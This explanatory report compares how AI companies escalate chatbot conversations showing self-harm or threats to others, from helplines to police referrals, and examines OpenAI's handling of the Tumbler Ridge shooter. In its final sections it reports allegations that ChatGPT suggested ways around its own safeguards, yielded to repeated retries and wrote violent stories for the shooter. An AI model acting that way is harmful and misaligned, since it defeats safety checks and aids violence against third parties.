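# When AI companies act on signs of self-harm and on threats to others: why the thresholds differ and what a consistent policy would require

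## What does it mean to escalate a conversation with a chatbot?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI are among the best known. People use them for homework, coding and travel planning, and also to talk about grief, quarrels and thoughts they have told nobody else. Some of these conversations contain signs that someone may get hurt, either the user, who writes about suicide or self-harm, or someone the user writes about.

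Companies store users' conversations with chatbots, and some run software that searches them for signs of self-harm or threats to others. Escalation means any step beyond the chatbot's ordinary reply that a company takes because a conversation contains signs of danger. The step can be as small as showing a helpline number or as serious as contacting the police, who may go to the user's home. Companies require signs of greater danger for some steps than for others, and they may apply a different standard when the user is at risk than when someone else is.

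### From flag to decision

Suppose a man named Colin types this into ChatGPT: "Dave reported me again. I'll be waiting for him on Monday, and he won't be getting up." Among the large American companies, OpenAI has published the fullest account of what would happen next. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 public documents from six companies for *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* They found that only OpenAI disclosed both its procedure, from detecting a message to contacting the police, and the test it uses to decide whether to contact them.

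OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with software. The company uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat"), reasoning models, blocklists and other monitoring tools. These tools examine behaviour as well as words, and OpenAI notes that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several. The tools might flag Colin's sentence by itself, but flag a milder one only after weeks of similar messages about Dave.

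Software may flag Colin's message even if he is only drafting a play, quoting a film or venting after a bad shift, so a trained reviewer reads the message, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in his use of the service. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find that Colin has broken the company's rules, or pass the case on for closer study. OpenAI investigates further only in a limited number of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators then rate the overall risk against structured criteria, which the company has not published, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company decides whether to tell anyone outside only after these steps.

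Colin wrote to get an answer from a machine, but several people may have then read his words for purposes he did not have in mind. Cheon and colleagues divide the route to the police into five stages (conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use) and argue that each change of reader or purpose needs its own justification. They also distinguish disclosure to a parent, a person the user has chosen or a crisis service, which mainly brings care, from disclosure to the police or another state authority, which can turn the conversation into a lead or a piece of evidence.

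Some responses require no human review. For example, ChatGPT can show a helpline number in its reply, seconds after the user's message.

### The escalation ladder

The possible steps in escalating a conversation, from least to most intrusive for the user, are a supportive reply, human review, account restriction, an alert to a personal contact, a call to emergency services, and a referral to the police. A company need not work through them in order. It can close an account and call the police on the same afternoon, or alert a relative and leave the account alone.

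The lowest level of escalation is a supportive reply. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that when a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers them to the 988 crisis line in the United States or to the Samaritans in Britain. This reply doesn't reveal what the user wrote to anyone else. Helpline messages and handovers to a crisis counsellor are both supportive measures, meaning steps intended to help the user.

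In human review, a stranger reads a conversation that the user may have thought was private. Nothing on the user's screen has to change when this happens.

Account restriction limits or removes a user's access to a chatbot. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules may lose access to the company's systems. OpenAI has also announced milder measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company said in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat by itself when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. After several such endings, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account.

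A contact alert is a notice to a parent, or to a person the user has named, that the user may be at risk. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one version for adults. The user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in. The message contains no part of the chat.

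Calling the emergency services goes a step further, because it sends a responder to someone who may not want one. The company takes this step only when it contacts the services itself. Urging a user to ring an emergency number, as ChatGPT does, is still a supportive measure, because the user decides whether to call. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, the company will try to contact the parents and, if it can't reach them, will contact the authorities if harm is imminent. The likely result is a welfare check, in which police or other responders visit a person to see whether they are safe.

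The highest level of escalation is police referral, in which a company tells police about a user's conversation without having been asked. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a referral by Anthropic. A woman in Florida had allegedly threatened, in a chat with Claude, to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her at home after the company passed the conversation on. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The same officers might respond to a referral or carry out a welfare check, but a welfare check is meant to find out whether someone is all right, while a referral can lead to a charge against the person who wrote the message.

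### Thresholds, false alarms and missed cases

A threshold is how likely and how serious a danger must appear before a company takes a given step. Each step has its own threshold, so a conversation doesn't become "dangerous" at a single point that triggers every step. A company that says it acts on signs of danger tells its users little unless it says which action it means.

Thresholds differ because a mistake does more harm with some responses than with others. A false alarm means acting on a person who was not dangerous, and a missed case means failing to act on a person who was. If ChatGPT shows a helpline number to a novelist who is working on a sad chapter, the novelist loses a few seconds. If police come to the novelist's house, the harm is far greater, and an apology does not undo it. When a company lowers a threshold, it misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. Better detection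 can reduce both errors, but as long as detection is imperfect, somebody has to choose the balance, and a sensible balance for a helpline message is a poor one for a police referral.

The thresholds that companies have published support this. Meta has said, in a passage that Cheon and colleagues reproduce, that it will "err on the side of caution" and alert parents when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. That is a low bar, and Meta has accepted that some alerts will be needless. OpenAI sets a higher bar for police referral. The danger must be imminent and credible, meaning that the harm seems close in time and the person seems likely to carry it out. Colin's message suggests imminent danger because Monday is near. Whether the danger is credible depends on facts missing from the message, such as whether he has a weapon, whether he knows where Dave will be and whether he has talked this way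 every week for a year without doing anything.

OpenAI does not require a user to state the target, means and timing before it will refer a case, which makes sense because few people planning an attack would type out all three. But Cheon and colleagues point out that "imminent and credible" describes a degree of risk without specifying which facts establish it. Reviewers therefore have to rely heavily on their own judgment, and two careful reviewers could disagree about Colin's conversation. The other five companies in Cheon and colleagues' study do not limit police referral to imminent danger. Meta and Microsoft list emergencies as one ground among several, and the referral provisions of Anthropic, Google and xAI do not mention imminence as a condition.

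False alarms and missed cases each occur at a particular level of escalation. Before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, OpenAI had suspended the attacker's account but had not told the police, so it acted at one level and missed the case at another. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of failures at a lower level, where the company alerts a contact.

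### Two messages on the same ladder

Suppose a woman named Ruth writes to ChatGPT on the same evening as Colin: "I've written the letters. I don't think I'll be here on Monday." She is also an adult, and some months ago she named her sister as her trusted contact. Her message and Colin's are similarly vague about means and mention the same day. The table shows how OpenAI's published rules apply to both messages at each stage of escalation.

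| Step | Ruth, who writes of suicide | Colin, who threatens Dave |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply | ChatGPT offers a helpline and encourages her to talk to someone | ChatGPT refuses to help with any plan and answers more guardedly |
| Human review | Reviewers decide whether to alert her sister | Reviewers decide whether he has broken the rules and how dangerous he is |
| Account restriction | Does not feature in OpenAI's account of its help for people in distress | ChatGPT may end the chat; OpenAI may pause or close the account |
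| Contact alert | Her sister gets a short notice if reviewers see a serious concern | None |
| Emergency services | ChatGPT may urge her to call; OpenAI describes no call of its own for an adult | No separate step; a serious case goes to the police |
| Police referral | No, under the practice OpenAI has stated | Yes, if the danger looks imminent and credible |

OpenAI is quicker to offer support and alert a contact for Ruth than for Colin. Talk of suicide is enough to bring up the helpline, and her sister may be alerted within the hour if there is a "serious safety concern", a looser test than the one for police. Nobody gets a comparable message about Colin. However, OpenAI may report Colin to the police, while it has said that it does not refer self-harm cases to them, citing respect for people's privacy. It is therefore readier to act on self-harm at some steps but not at others. The difference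 here comes from who would be hurt rather than from timing, since both messages point to Monday.

The reversal begins with measures milder than calling the police. Companies also restrict accounts in cases like Colin's rather than Ruth's. This makes some sense, because a ban is meant to show someone that they have done something unacceptable. Ruth has not, and closing her account would take away the place where she was talking.

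If Ruth had never named a trusted contact, OpenAI's published steps would have it offer her a helpline and encourage her to seek help, but it would not contact anyone in her life. If she had been sixteen, her parents might have received an alert, provided their account was linked to hers, and under Altman's exception the company could have contacted the authorities if nobody could reach her parents. Bot Mutiny notes that since July 2026 OpenAI has also told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. Alerts about self-harm can come earlier, when a teenager shows signs of acute distress but has broken no rule.

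It is harder to say how far the pattern holds at other companies. Meta also alerts parents about self-harm. But of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues examined, only OpenAI limits police referral to risks to other people. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft say they may share a user's information with law enforcement and do not set that limit, while Google and xAI do not specify who might receive it. These five companies' documents do not rule out a police referral about someone like Ruth, though they do not show that one has happened. Rijo observes that OpenAI gave almost no detail about its 200 referrals, so the figure does not help to test its rule.

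### When one message signals both dangers

Some messages suggest combined risk, which is danger to the user and to others at once, as in murder-suicide. A third user, Peter, writes, "She's taking the children on Friday. I won't let that happen. None of us will be here by then." Peter sounds despairing, and he may also be about to kill his family.

If the reviewer treats the case as self-harm, Peter sees a helpline number and his trusted contact receives a brief notice. If he nominated his wife, the notice goes to one of the people he is threatening. It says that self-harm came up and encourages her to check in on him. The notice leaves out the content of the chat, which protects Ruth's privacy with little risk to her sister, but Peter's wife could go to him without knowing of the danger to herself or the children.

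If the reviewer instead treats the message as a threat, OpenAI may close Peter's account and call the police. Peter then loses the chatbot that was giving him a crisis line, and the next people to reach him may be armed officers, who may treat him as a suspect although he is also suicidal. Under OpenAI's published test, the danger to his wife and children is enough for a referral if it looks imminent and credible, and his own risk of suicide doesn't change that. But the reviewer has to notice the threat first, and on a quick reading the message can look like a suicide note.

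## What do AI companies do about self-harm, and what about threats to others?

The response to Ruth, Colin or Peter depends partly on which company's chatbot they use. OpenAI has separate rules for self-harm and violence. Meta has detailed rules for self-harm but only general ones for violence. Anthropic has a protocol on suicide, but its clause on reporting users to the police covers damage to property as well as danger to life. Google, Microsoft and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, rely on general terms that do not distinguish self-harm from violence.

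### OpenAI's rules from 2025 to 2026

In one sentence of its August 2025 notice, OpenAI wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. The company did not repeat that sentence when it wrote about violence in April 2026 or about trusted contacts in May, but it has not withdrawn it, and Cheon and colleagues treated it as still in force in October 2026. The word "currently" means that the sentence describes OpenAI's practice without promising to continue it.

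Under the same notice, OpenAI handled threats to others differently. When a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone, it sent the conversation to a small team that could ban accounts. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company might refer the case to the police. Privacy can't be the whole reason for this difference, since Colin's chats are as private as Ruth's.

In autumn 2025 OpenAI added parental controls, which let a parent link an account to a teenager's. The parent can't read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification if its software and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. The notification gives only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. OpenAI's policy is less clear for cases where nobody can reach the parent. Altman wrote in 2025 that the company would then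 contact the authorities if harm was imminent, while ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* said OpenAI was considering such a policy. OpenAI's notices of April and May 2026 mention alerting parents but not contacting the authorities about a suicidal teenager.

OpenAI's rule on violence has changed more. In August 2025 the company wrote that it "may" refer a case. In February 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible. In April 2026 it wrote "we notify law enforcement" when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. That reads like a rule instead of an option, although the emergency disclosure exception in US law leaves the choice to the company. The newer wording is also tighter in requiring that the risk be credible, but looser in no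 longer requiring that the harm be serious and physical.

The April notice also covers bans. OpenAI aims to immediately ban users who have broken its rules on violence, close their other accounts and block new ones. Users can appeal. Most cases end there, and nobody besides the company and the user hears of them.

Trusted Contact followed in May. Both people must be adults, and in South Korea the contact must be at least 19. Either can withdraw at any time. OpenAI warns the user that it may notify the contact before any reviewer has looked at the case. Ruth would therefore have time to ring her sister about Monday herself before OpenAI notified her. She could also remove her sister as her contact, or stop typing. OpenAI describes no such warning for a user like Colin before it contacts the police.

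The company concedes that a notification may not reflect exactly what a user is going through. It has not published how often it meets its one-hour target for reviews. Staffing may be a problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages, though they may not be the people who handle Trusted Contact.

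The latest changes came on 30 October 2026 and concern violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when a question looks harmless. Bot Mutiny adds that ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, a term OpenAI did not define. The company is also working on a way to notify parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeated talk of violence.

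These measures, along with the new power to end a chat or pause an account, give OpenAI milder ways to act earlier on threats to others, as it already had for self-harm. In August 2025 its notice offered little between a refusal and a ban for someone like Colin, and the next step was to involve the police. The new measures mostly restrict Colin, though, and none of them brings in a friend or a counsellor, as Trusted Contact might for Ruth.

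OpenAI has worked on self-harm and threats to others together when improving ChatGPT's replies. In a 2026 post on recognising risk that builds up over time, it reported tests in which ChatGPT received short summaries of safety-relevant context. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations, so some presumably got details wrong.

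### Meta's alerts and Anthropic's helplines

Meta is more willing than OpenAI to alert a parent. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), published in July, covers parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to extend them worldwide by the end of the year. A dedicated AI system looks for chats in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly, and a person checks every flagged chat before an alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is still ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent. OpenAI's notice instead refers to "rare cases" and "acute distress". A fifteen-year-old who writes "I wish I could sleep until this is all over" might therefore trigger an alert on Instagram but not on ChatGPT.

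Meta also plans to go further than OpenAI with adults. It is building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that someone of any age is at imminent risk of suicide. Meta presents this as an extension of its practice on Facebook and Instagram, where it made more than 19,000 such referrals in the previous year about posts that suggested a credible risk. Many of those referrals helped first responders carry out welfare checks. Unlike a Facebook post, though, a chat with Meta AI has no readers until a reviewer opens it. If Meta completes the plan, Ruth's message could bring a responder to her door, the outcome OpenAI said it was avoiding out of respect for privacy.

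Meta's rules on threats to others are much less specific. Its privacy policy, as reproduced by Cheon and colleagues, lists seven situations in which the company may share information with the police, including preventing fraud, protecting Meta's property, and emergencies "such as risk of death or imminent bodily harm". Under its terms of service, Meta may respond to harmful conduct in several ways, including offering help, disabling an account or contacting law enforcement. The terms set no threshold for any of these steps and leave the choice to the company's "assessment".

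Anthropic's published measures on self-harm focus mostly on responding supportively to the user. In its December 2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic described a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts. When it finds them, a banner offers the user a helpline, a chat with a trained professional or local resources. The listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. The banner also appears for fiction about suicide.

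In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, one of its leading models at the time, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. Anthropic also had the model take over partway through real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. It recovered in 91% of them, against 36% for the earlier Opus 4.1. Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that reviews technology for families, tested Claude using accounts that represented teenagers. Claude offered crisis resources and kept to its position when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. None of these tests measured what people did after the chat, such as whether they rang a helpline.

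Anthropic has published much less about steps beyond the banner. Its suicide and self-harm protocol mentions internal procedures for concerns that reach it by other routes, such as a report from another person. Anthropic then assesses how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is, but the protocol does not set out what happens next. Anthropic has no contact alert, and it has no alert for parents because Claude.ai is for adults only and it closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. If Ruth were sixteen and mentioned her age to Claude, she would see the banner and might then lose her account, and under the published rules Anthropic would not tell anyone at home.

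Anthropic relies on its privacy policy and terms of service when it acts on threats. The privacy policy lets it share data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property". The terms let it report a user at its "sole discretion". Its report to the Florida police shows that it uses these powers. The wording doesn't limit them to threats against others, because "any person" includes the user.

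### Google, Microsoft and xAI

The other three companies tell users even less. Google may share personal information outside the company to protect the "rights, property or safety" of Google, its users or the public. Human reviewers read some Gemini chats, but Google does not link that review to any decision to contact the police. xAI may disclose users' messages to protect the personal safety of "any person", but it doesn't say to whom. People who use Grok inside the social network X are subject to X's policies instead, which Cheon and colleagues did not review.

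Microsoft explicitly says it may give the police limited information without a request in an emergency that could kill or badly injure someone. It may also report crimes against itself, its employees or its customers.

Google and Microsoft group suicide with violence elsewhere in their rules. When a government agency asks Google for data in an emergency, the company may help in cases of "suicide prevention" as well as bomb threats and school shootings. Microsoft occasionally reports a user who seems about to harm "themselves or someone else" after a public post on one of its forums, a post on its Xbox network or a tip from another customer. Neither rule covers a private chat that the company itself has flagged. But they suggest that OpenAI's separation of the two dangers is unusual, and that large technology companies had tended to treat suicide risk like other emergencies.

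The table lists each company's published rules for each step. A dash means that the company's notices do not cover the step or that Cheon and colleagues did not examine it.

| Company and danger | Supportive reply | Human review | Account restriction | Contact alert | Emergency services | Police referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, self-harm | Helpline and encouragement to seek help | Before any alert | – | Linked parents, or an adult's trusted contact | Only for under-18s, under Altman's 2025 exception | Not made, under the 2025 notice |
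| OpenAI, threats | Refusal and more guarded answers | Before a referral | Ended chat, pause or ban | Linked parents, if OpenAI closes a teenager's account | – | If imminent and credible |
| Meta, self-harm | Helpline and advice to tell a trusted adult | Before any alert | – | Supervising parents | In development, for all ages | Not ruled out |
| Meta, threats | – | Possible | Possible | – | – | Possible, and not only in emergencies |
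| Anthropic, self-harm | Banner with helplines | – | Only because a user is under 18 | – | – | Not ruled out |
| Anthropic, threats | – | Took place in the Florida case | – | – | – | At the company's discretion |
| Google, either danger | – | Reviewers read some chats | – | – | – | Possible; recipient not named |
| Microsoft, either danger | – | – | – | – | – | Possible, including in emergencies |
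| xAI, either danger | – | Staff may read chats | – | – | – | Possible; recipient not named |

### How the six companies compare

Cheon and colleagues provide the only systematic comparison of all six companies. Three evaluators, who also co-wrote the study, read the 27 documents and made eight judgements about each company, such as whether it refers only imminent dangers and whether it tells users afterwards. Working separately, all three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements (85%). They split two to one on the other seven, and the study used the majority view.

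The evaluators agreed most often on the points that matter most for Ruth and Colin. They agreed about all six companies on whether the danger must be imminent for a referral, who receives the referral, who decides and whether the user hears of it later. They agreed about only three companies on what information goes to the police. But the evaluators were colleagues working from the same guidelines, and as Cheon and colleagues acknowledge, their agreement shows that they were consistent, not that the guidelines are sound. The study covers only public documents, so a company with careful internal rules but a vague privacy policy would look worse than it deserves.

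The other five companies are no more open than OpenAI about which facts decide a referral, so users of the six chatbots cannot tell whether owning a gun, naming a date or repeating a threat would change the decision. No company requires reviewers to be able to identify who is in danger.

None of the six promised to tell users that it had referred them, either, even though five of them promise, with exceptions, to tell users when a government asks for their data. Google and Meta will send a late notice once an emergency has passed. OpenAI would normally tell Colin if the police asked for his chats, but if it sent them unasked, he might not find out until officers came to his door.

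He also would not know how much they had read. Only Microsoft wrote that it passes on "limited information", and it did not explain the limit. OpenAI's safety notice does not specify how much it shares, and its privacy policy allows it to share personal data, including information about a user's interactions with ChatGPT. A referral about a single threat against Dave could in principle include months of conversation about Colin's health or marriage.

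### When a safety notice and a privacy policy conflict

Suppose Colin had threatened to burn Dave's empty car rather than hurt Dave. Under OpenAI's April safety notice, the company would have no ground for a referral unless the fire put someone at risk. Its US privacy policy, updated in September 2026, is broader. Under that policy, OpenAI could share Colin's data with the government to protect public safety or its own rights and property, or because it had decided "in our sole discretion" that he had broken its terms or the law. OpenAI has not said which document governs.

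The evaluators first read the broad clauses as powers the companies had reserved. Cheon and colleagues then decided instead that a document written specifically about referral outranks a general one, and the evaluators revisited the seven judgements this affected, three about OpenAI and four about Microsoft. OpenAI counted as limiting referral to violence, imminent danger and risks to other people only after this change.

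If the broad text prevails, none of the six companies has any of these limits, and Microsoft no longer counts as limiting the information it hands over. The study's most favourable finding about OpenAI therefore depends on a principle that OpenAI has never adopted in writing. The principle is reasonable, since people who want to know when a company calls the police will look for a notice about that. But a company's lawyers could defend the other reading if a referral led to a dispute.

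On either reading, OpenAI is the only company to state that people make the decision, to set out the steps from detection to referral, and to exclude self-harm from police referral. Even so, Ruth might not find the exclusion fully reassuring, because the same privacy policy allows OpenAI to share data to protect the safety of its users, including her. OpenAI could resolve this by adding a sentence to the privacy policy that makes all referrals of conversations subject to the safety notice, as Cheon and colleagues suggest.

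Two other companies' results also depend on how one reads a passage. Anthropic mentions "imminent physical harm or death" in its policy on government requests. The study counted this as covering only cases where the authorities ask first, but if it also covers Anthropic's own referrals, Anthropic names imminent danger as one ground for them. Microsoft's statement about emergencies comes from a company-wide page that doesn't confirm whether it applies to conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Without that page, Microsoft's rules would be as vague as Google's.

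### How often companies act

OpenAI reported more than 200 police referrals from its chatbot in one quarter, the only such total that any of the six companies is known to have published. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not give the countries or agencies involved, the number of arrests, a figure for an earlier quarter, or the share of cases in which a user threatened a particular person. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports in support.

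OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows that governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten and disclosed data in response to one. So in a single quarter the company volunteered several times as many cases as it had received emergency requests in the previous six months. Most emergency contact between OpenAI and the police may now begin with the company's software and reviewers instead of an officer's request, which makes the unpublished criteria more important.

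There is no comparable number for self-harm. OpenAI has not published how many parents or trusted contacts it has alerted, and Meta's figure of 19,000 concerns posts, not chats. According to ConsumerAffairs, OpenAI found that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Without a count of alerts, nobody outside the company can tell how many of these users Trusted Contact reaches, or how often it alarms a relative for no reason.

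OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company has promised "relevant data" but, as Rijo points out, no particular figures, such as referrals by country or the number of banned accounts.

The closest thing to a count of Anthropic's reports to the police comes from a small local news site, the San Francisco Focal. Its article *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) cites records of at least nine reports that Anthropic made during the year about threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats that users had typed into Claude. Anthropic was therefore assessing threats against itself, and according to the site, it handed over users' identifying information even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. That would be consistent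 with Anthropic's terms, which contain no test of credibility, but would not meet the test that OpenAI has published.

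## What happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old named Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the secondary school, killed five students and an education assistant, and shot herself. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT over conversations about gun violence and decided not to tell the police.

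OpenAI, the police and the people suing the company agree on that outline. The two sides in court disagree about how the chatbot behaved and what the company should have done. Most of the public detail about the chats comes from one magazine's reporting and from legal complaints whose claims no court has tested.

### The flag, the debate and the ban

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI confirmed after the shooting that it had found the account in June 2025 with systems that scan for misuse, including possible help with violence. The user had described scenarios involving guns over several days. Reviewers found that she had broken the company's rules, and OpenAI closed the account. The reviewers also had to decide whether to refer her to the police.

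About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to refer the case to the police, and some wanted to do so. According to the American magazine Mother Jones (2026), company leaders decided that the case did not meet the test for a referral, which required a "credible and imminent" danger that someone would be hurt. The Wall Street Journal first reported these events, and OpenAI later confirmed them. In a lawsuit against the company, the government of British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that the leadership refused. OpenAI's confirmation does not establish whether its leaders settled a disagreement among the reviewers or overruled them.

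Van Rootselaar was still 17 that June. OpenAI did not yet have parental controls, and she was an adult by the time it introduced them in the autumn. After the chatbot's replies had failed to resolve the problem, OpenAI had few options between closing her account and calling the police. It closed the account, and nobody outside the company heard about the case.

### The second account

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices Tumbler Ridge, confirmed that OpenAI contacted investigators after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). The company said it had considered alerting Canadian authorities the year before.

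After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account despite its system for spotting banned users who come back. The company shared the second account with the police.

The ban therefore did not keep her off ChatGPT, and it may have made her harder to monitor. The messages that worried reviewers in June were on one account and her later messages were on another, so a reviewer who saw only the second account would have lacked that history. It is unclear whether any reviewer saw the second account. Mark Follman, the journalist who first reported on both sets of chats, asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged it. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the company declined to answer any of his questions.

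### "Credible and imminent planning"

OpenAI explained its June decision in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that from what it could see at the time, OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral. She did not suggest that the messages were harmless, and OpenAI had banned the user over them.

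O'Leary did not say whether the case fell short on credibility, imminence or evidence of any plan. But requiring "planning" is stricter than requiring "risk", the word in OpenAI's public test, because a person can be dangerous without typing out a plan. She also wrote in the letter that a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack even when violence could be imminent, and that OpenAI had therefore made its criteria more flexible. The June reviewers were probably looking for those details and did not find enough of them.

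Imminence is the hardest part of the test to apply to this case. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so it was not imminent in June in any ordinary sense. Evidence from a related prosecution supports this. US prosecutors have charged James Bryant, of Washington state, with conspiring with Van Rootselaar. According to the FBI's complaint, the two discussed preparations in messages that began in November 2025, but she did not ask him until January 2026 how he would react if she chose her old school instead of a mall. No evidence made public so far shows that she had a plan for the school when OpenAI read her chats.

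The reviewers may therefore have applied the imminence test correctly and still missed the case. A company that acts only when harm is imminent will pass over someone who is months away from acting, even if that person is serious. It can then catch the threat only if it sees the person again later, and OpenAI had just closed the account through which it was watching her.

### What OpenAI changed

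According to O'Leary, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today, under the looser criteria and with outside experts now helping on difficult cases. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, as the ministers had asked, so that referrals would reach them quickly.

The letter also covered earlier stages of the process. The company promised to get better at catching banned users who return and to review periodically how sensitive its automated detection of violence should be. It also said that ChatGPT would direct people in distress to helplines in their own country or region, a supportive measure in a letter otherwise almost entirely about violence.

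It is unclear when the looser criteria took effect. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining them with outside experts "several months ago", so some of the changes may date from before the shooting. If so, the company may already have had a lower threshold while Van Rootselaar was using her second account. That would have mattered only if the software flagged the account and somebody read it.

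O'Leary's claim about the June account is also difficult to check. OpenAI still requires a risk to be imminent and credible, yet messages that failed that test in 2025 would pass it in 2026. The company must now be reading "imminent" and "credible" more broadly or giving more weight to other signs, but it has not published its criteria. It also did not estimate how many other users it would report to the police as a result. OpenAI made this judgment after learning what the account's owner had done, whereas a reviewer assessing a similar account will not know what its owner is going to do.

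In the spring, Altman went further than the letter, telling the people of Tumbler Ridge in a message that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

### Who is suing, and over what

The families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that they alleged one model, GPT-4o, played a crucial role in the events. People who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. They accuse executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation.

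British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco later that month. The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that OpenAI had refused to give the government the shooter's chat history. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that OpenAI wanted the victims' cases heard in British Columbia because they raise questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Sharma replied that the decision not to report the shooter had been made in the United States.

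The families allege in their lawsuits that OpenAI knew enough to warn the police and did not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged or helped the shooter, which is why they accuse the company of aiding and abetting as well as negligence. A court could accept either claim and reject the other. Only the first concerns the threshold for reporting a user to the police, though ChatGPT's replies are relevant to it too, because OpenAI's reviewers could have read them.

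### What the chats are said to contain

Follman published his account in September 2026, after reviewing what he called "significant portions" of the shooter's ChatGPT history. He reported that it contained long violent fantasies, talk of becoming notorious, discussion of weapons, and uploaded images of violence and self-harm. According to his reporting, she told the chatbot from her second account what had happened to the first, and it suggested ways around its own safeguards. It sometimes refused her requests, but she often got what she wanted by trying again. She was still using ChatGPT on the day of the attack.

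OpenAI tried to keep the chats out of the public court record. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal them in full and allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of material about weapons and explosives. She noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting the disclosure of private messages, applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule out that the Act could apply.

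Fuller details of the complaints became public five days later. One comes from Mark Stacey, whose wife, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, was the education assistant killed at the school. According to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026), he alleges that the shooter repeatedly asked ChatGPT for stories in which she committed gun violence, and that the chatbot wrote them. Such requests are hard for a reviewer to assess because most people who ask for violent stories are not going to hurt anyone, though few of them repeatedly cast themselves as the killer.

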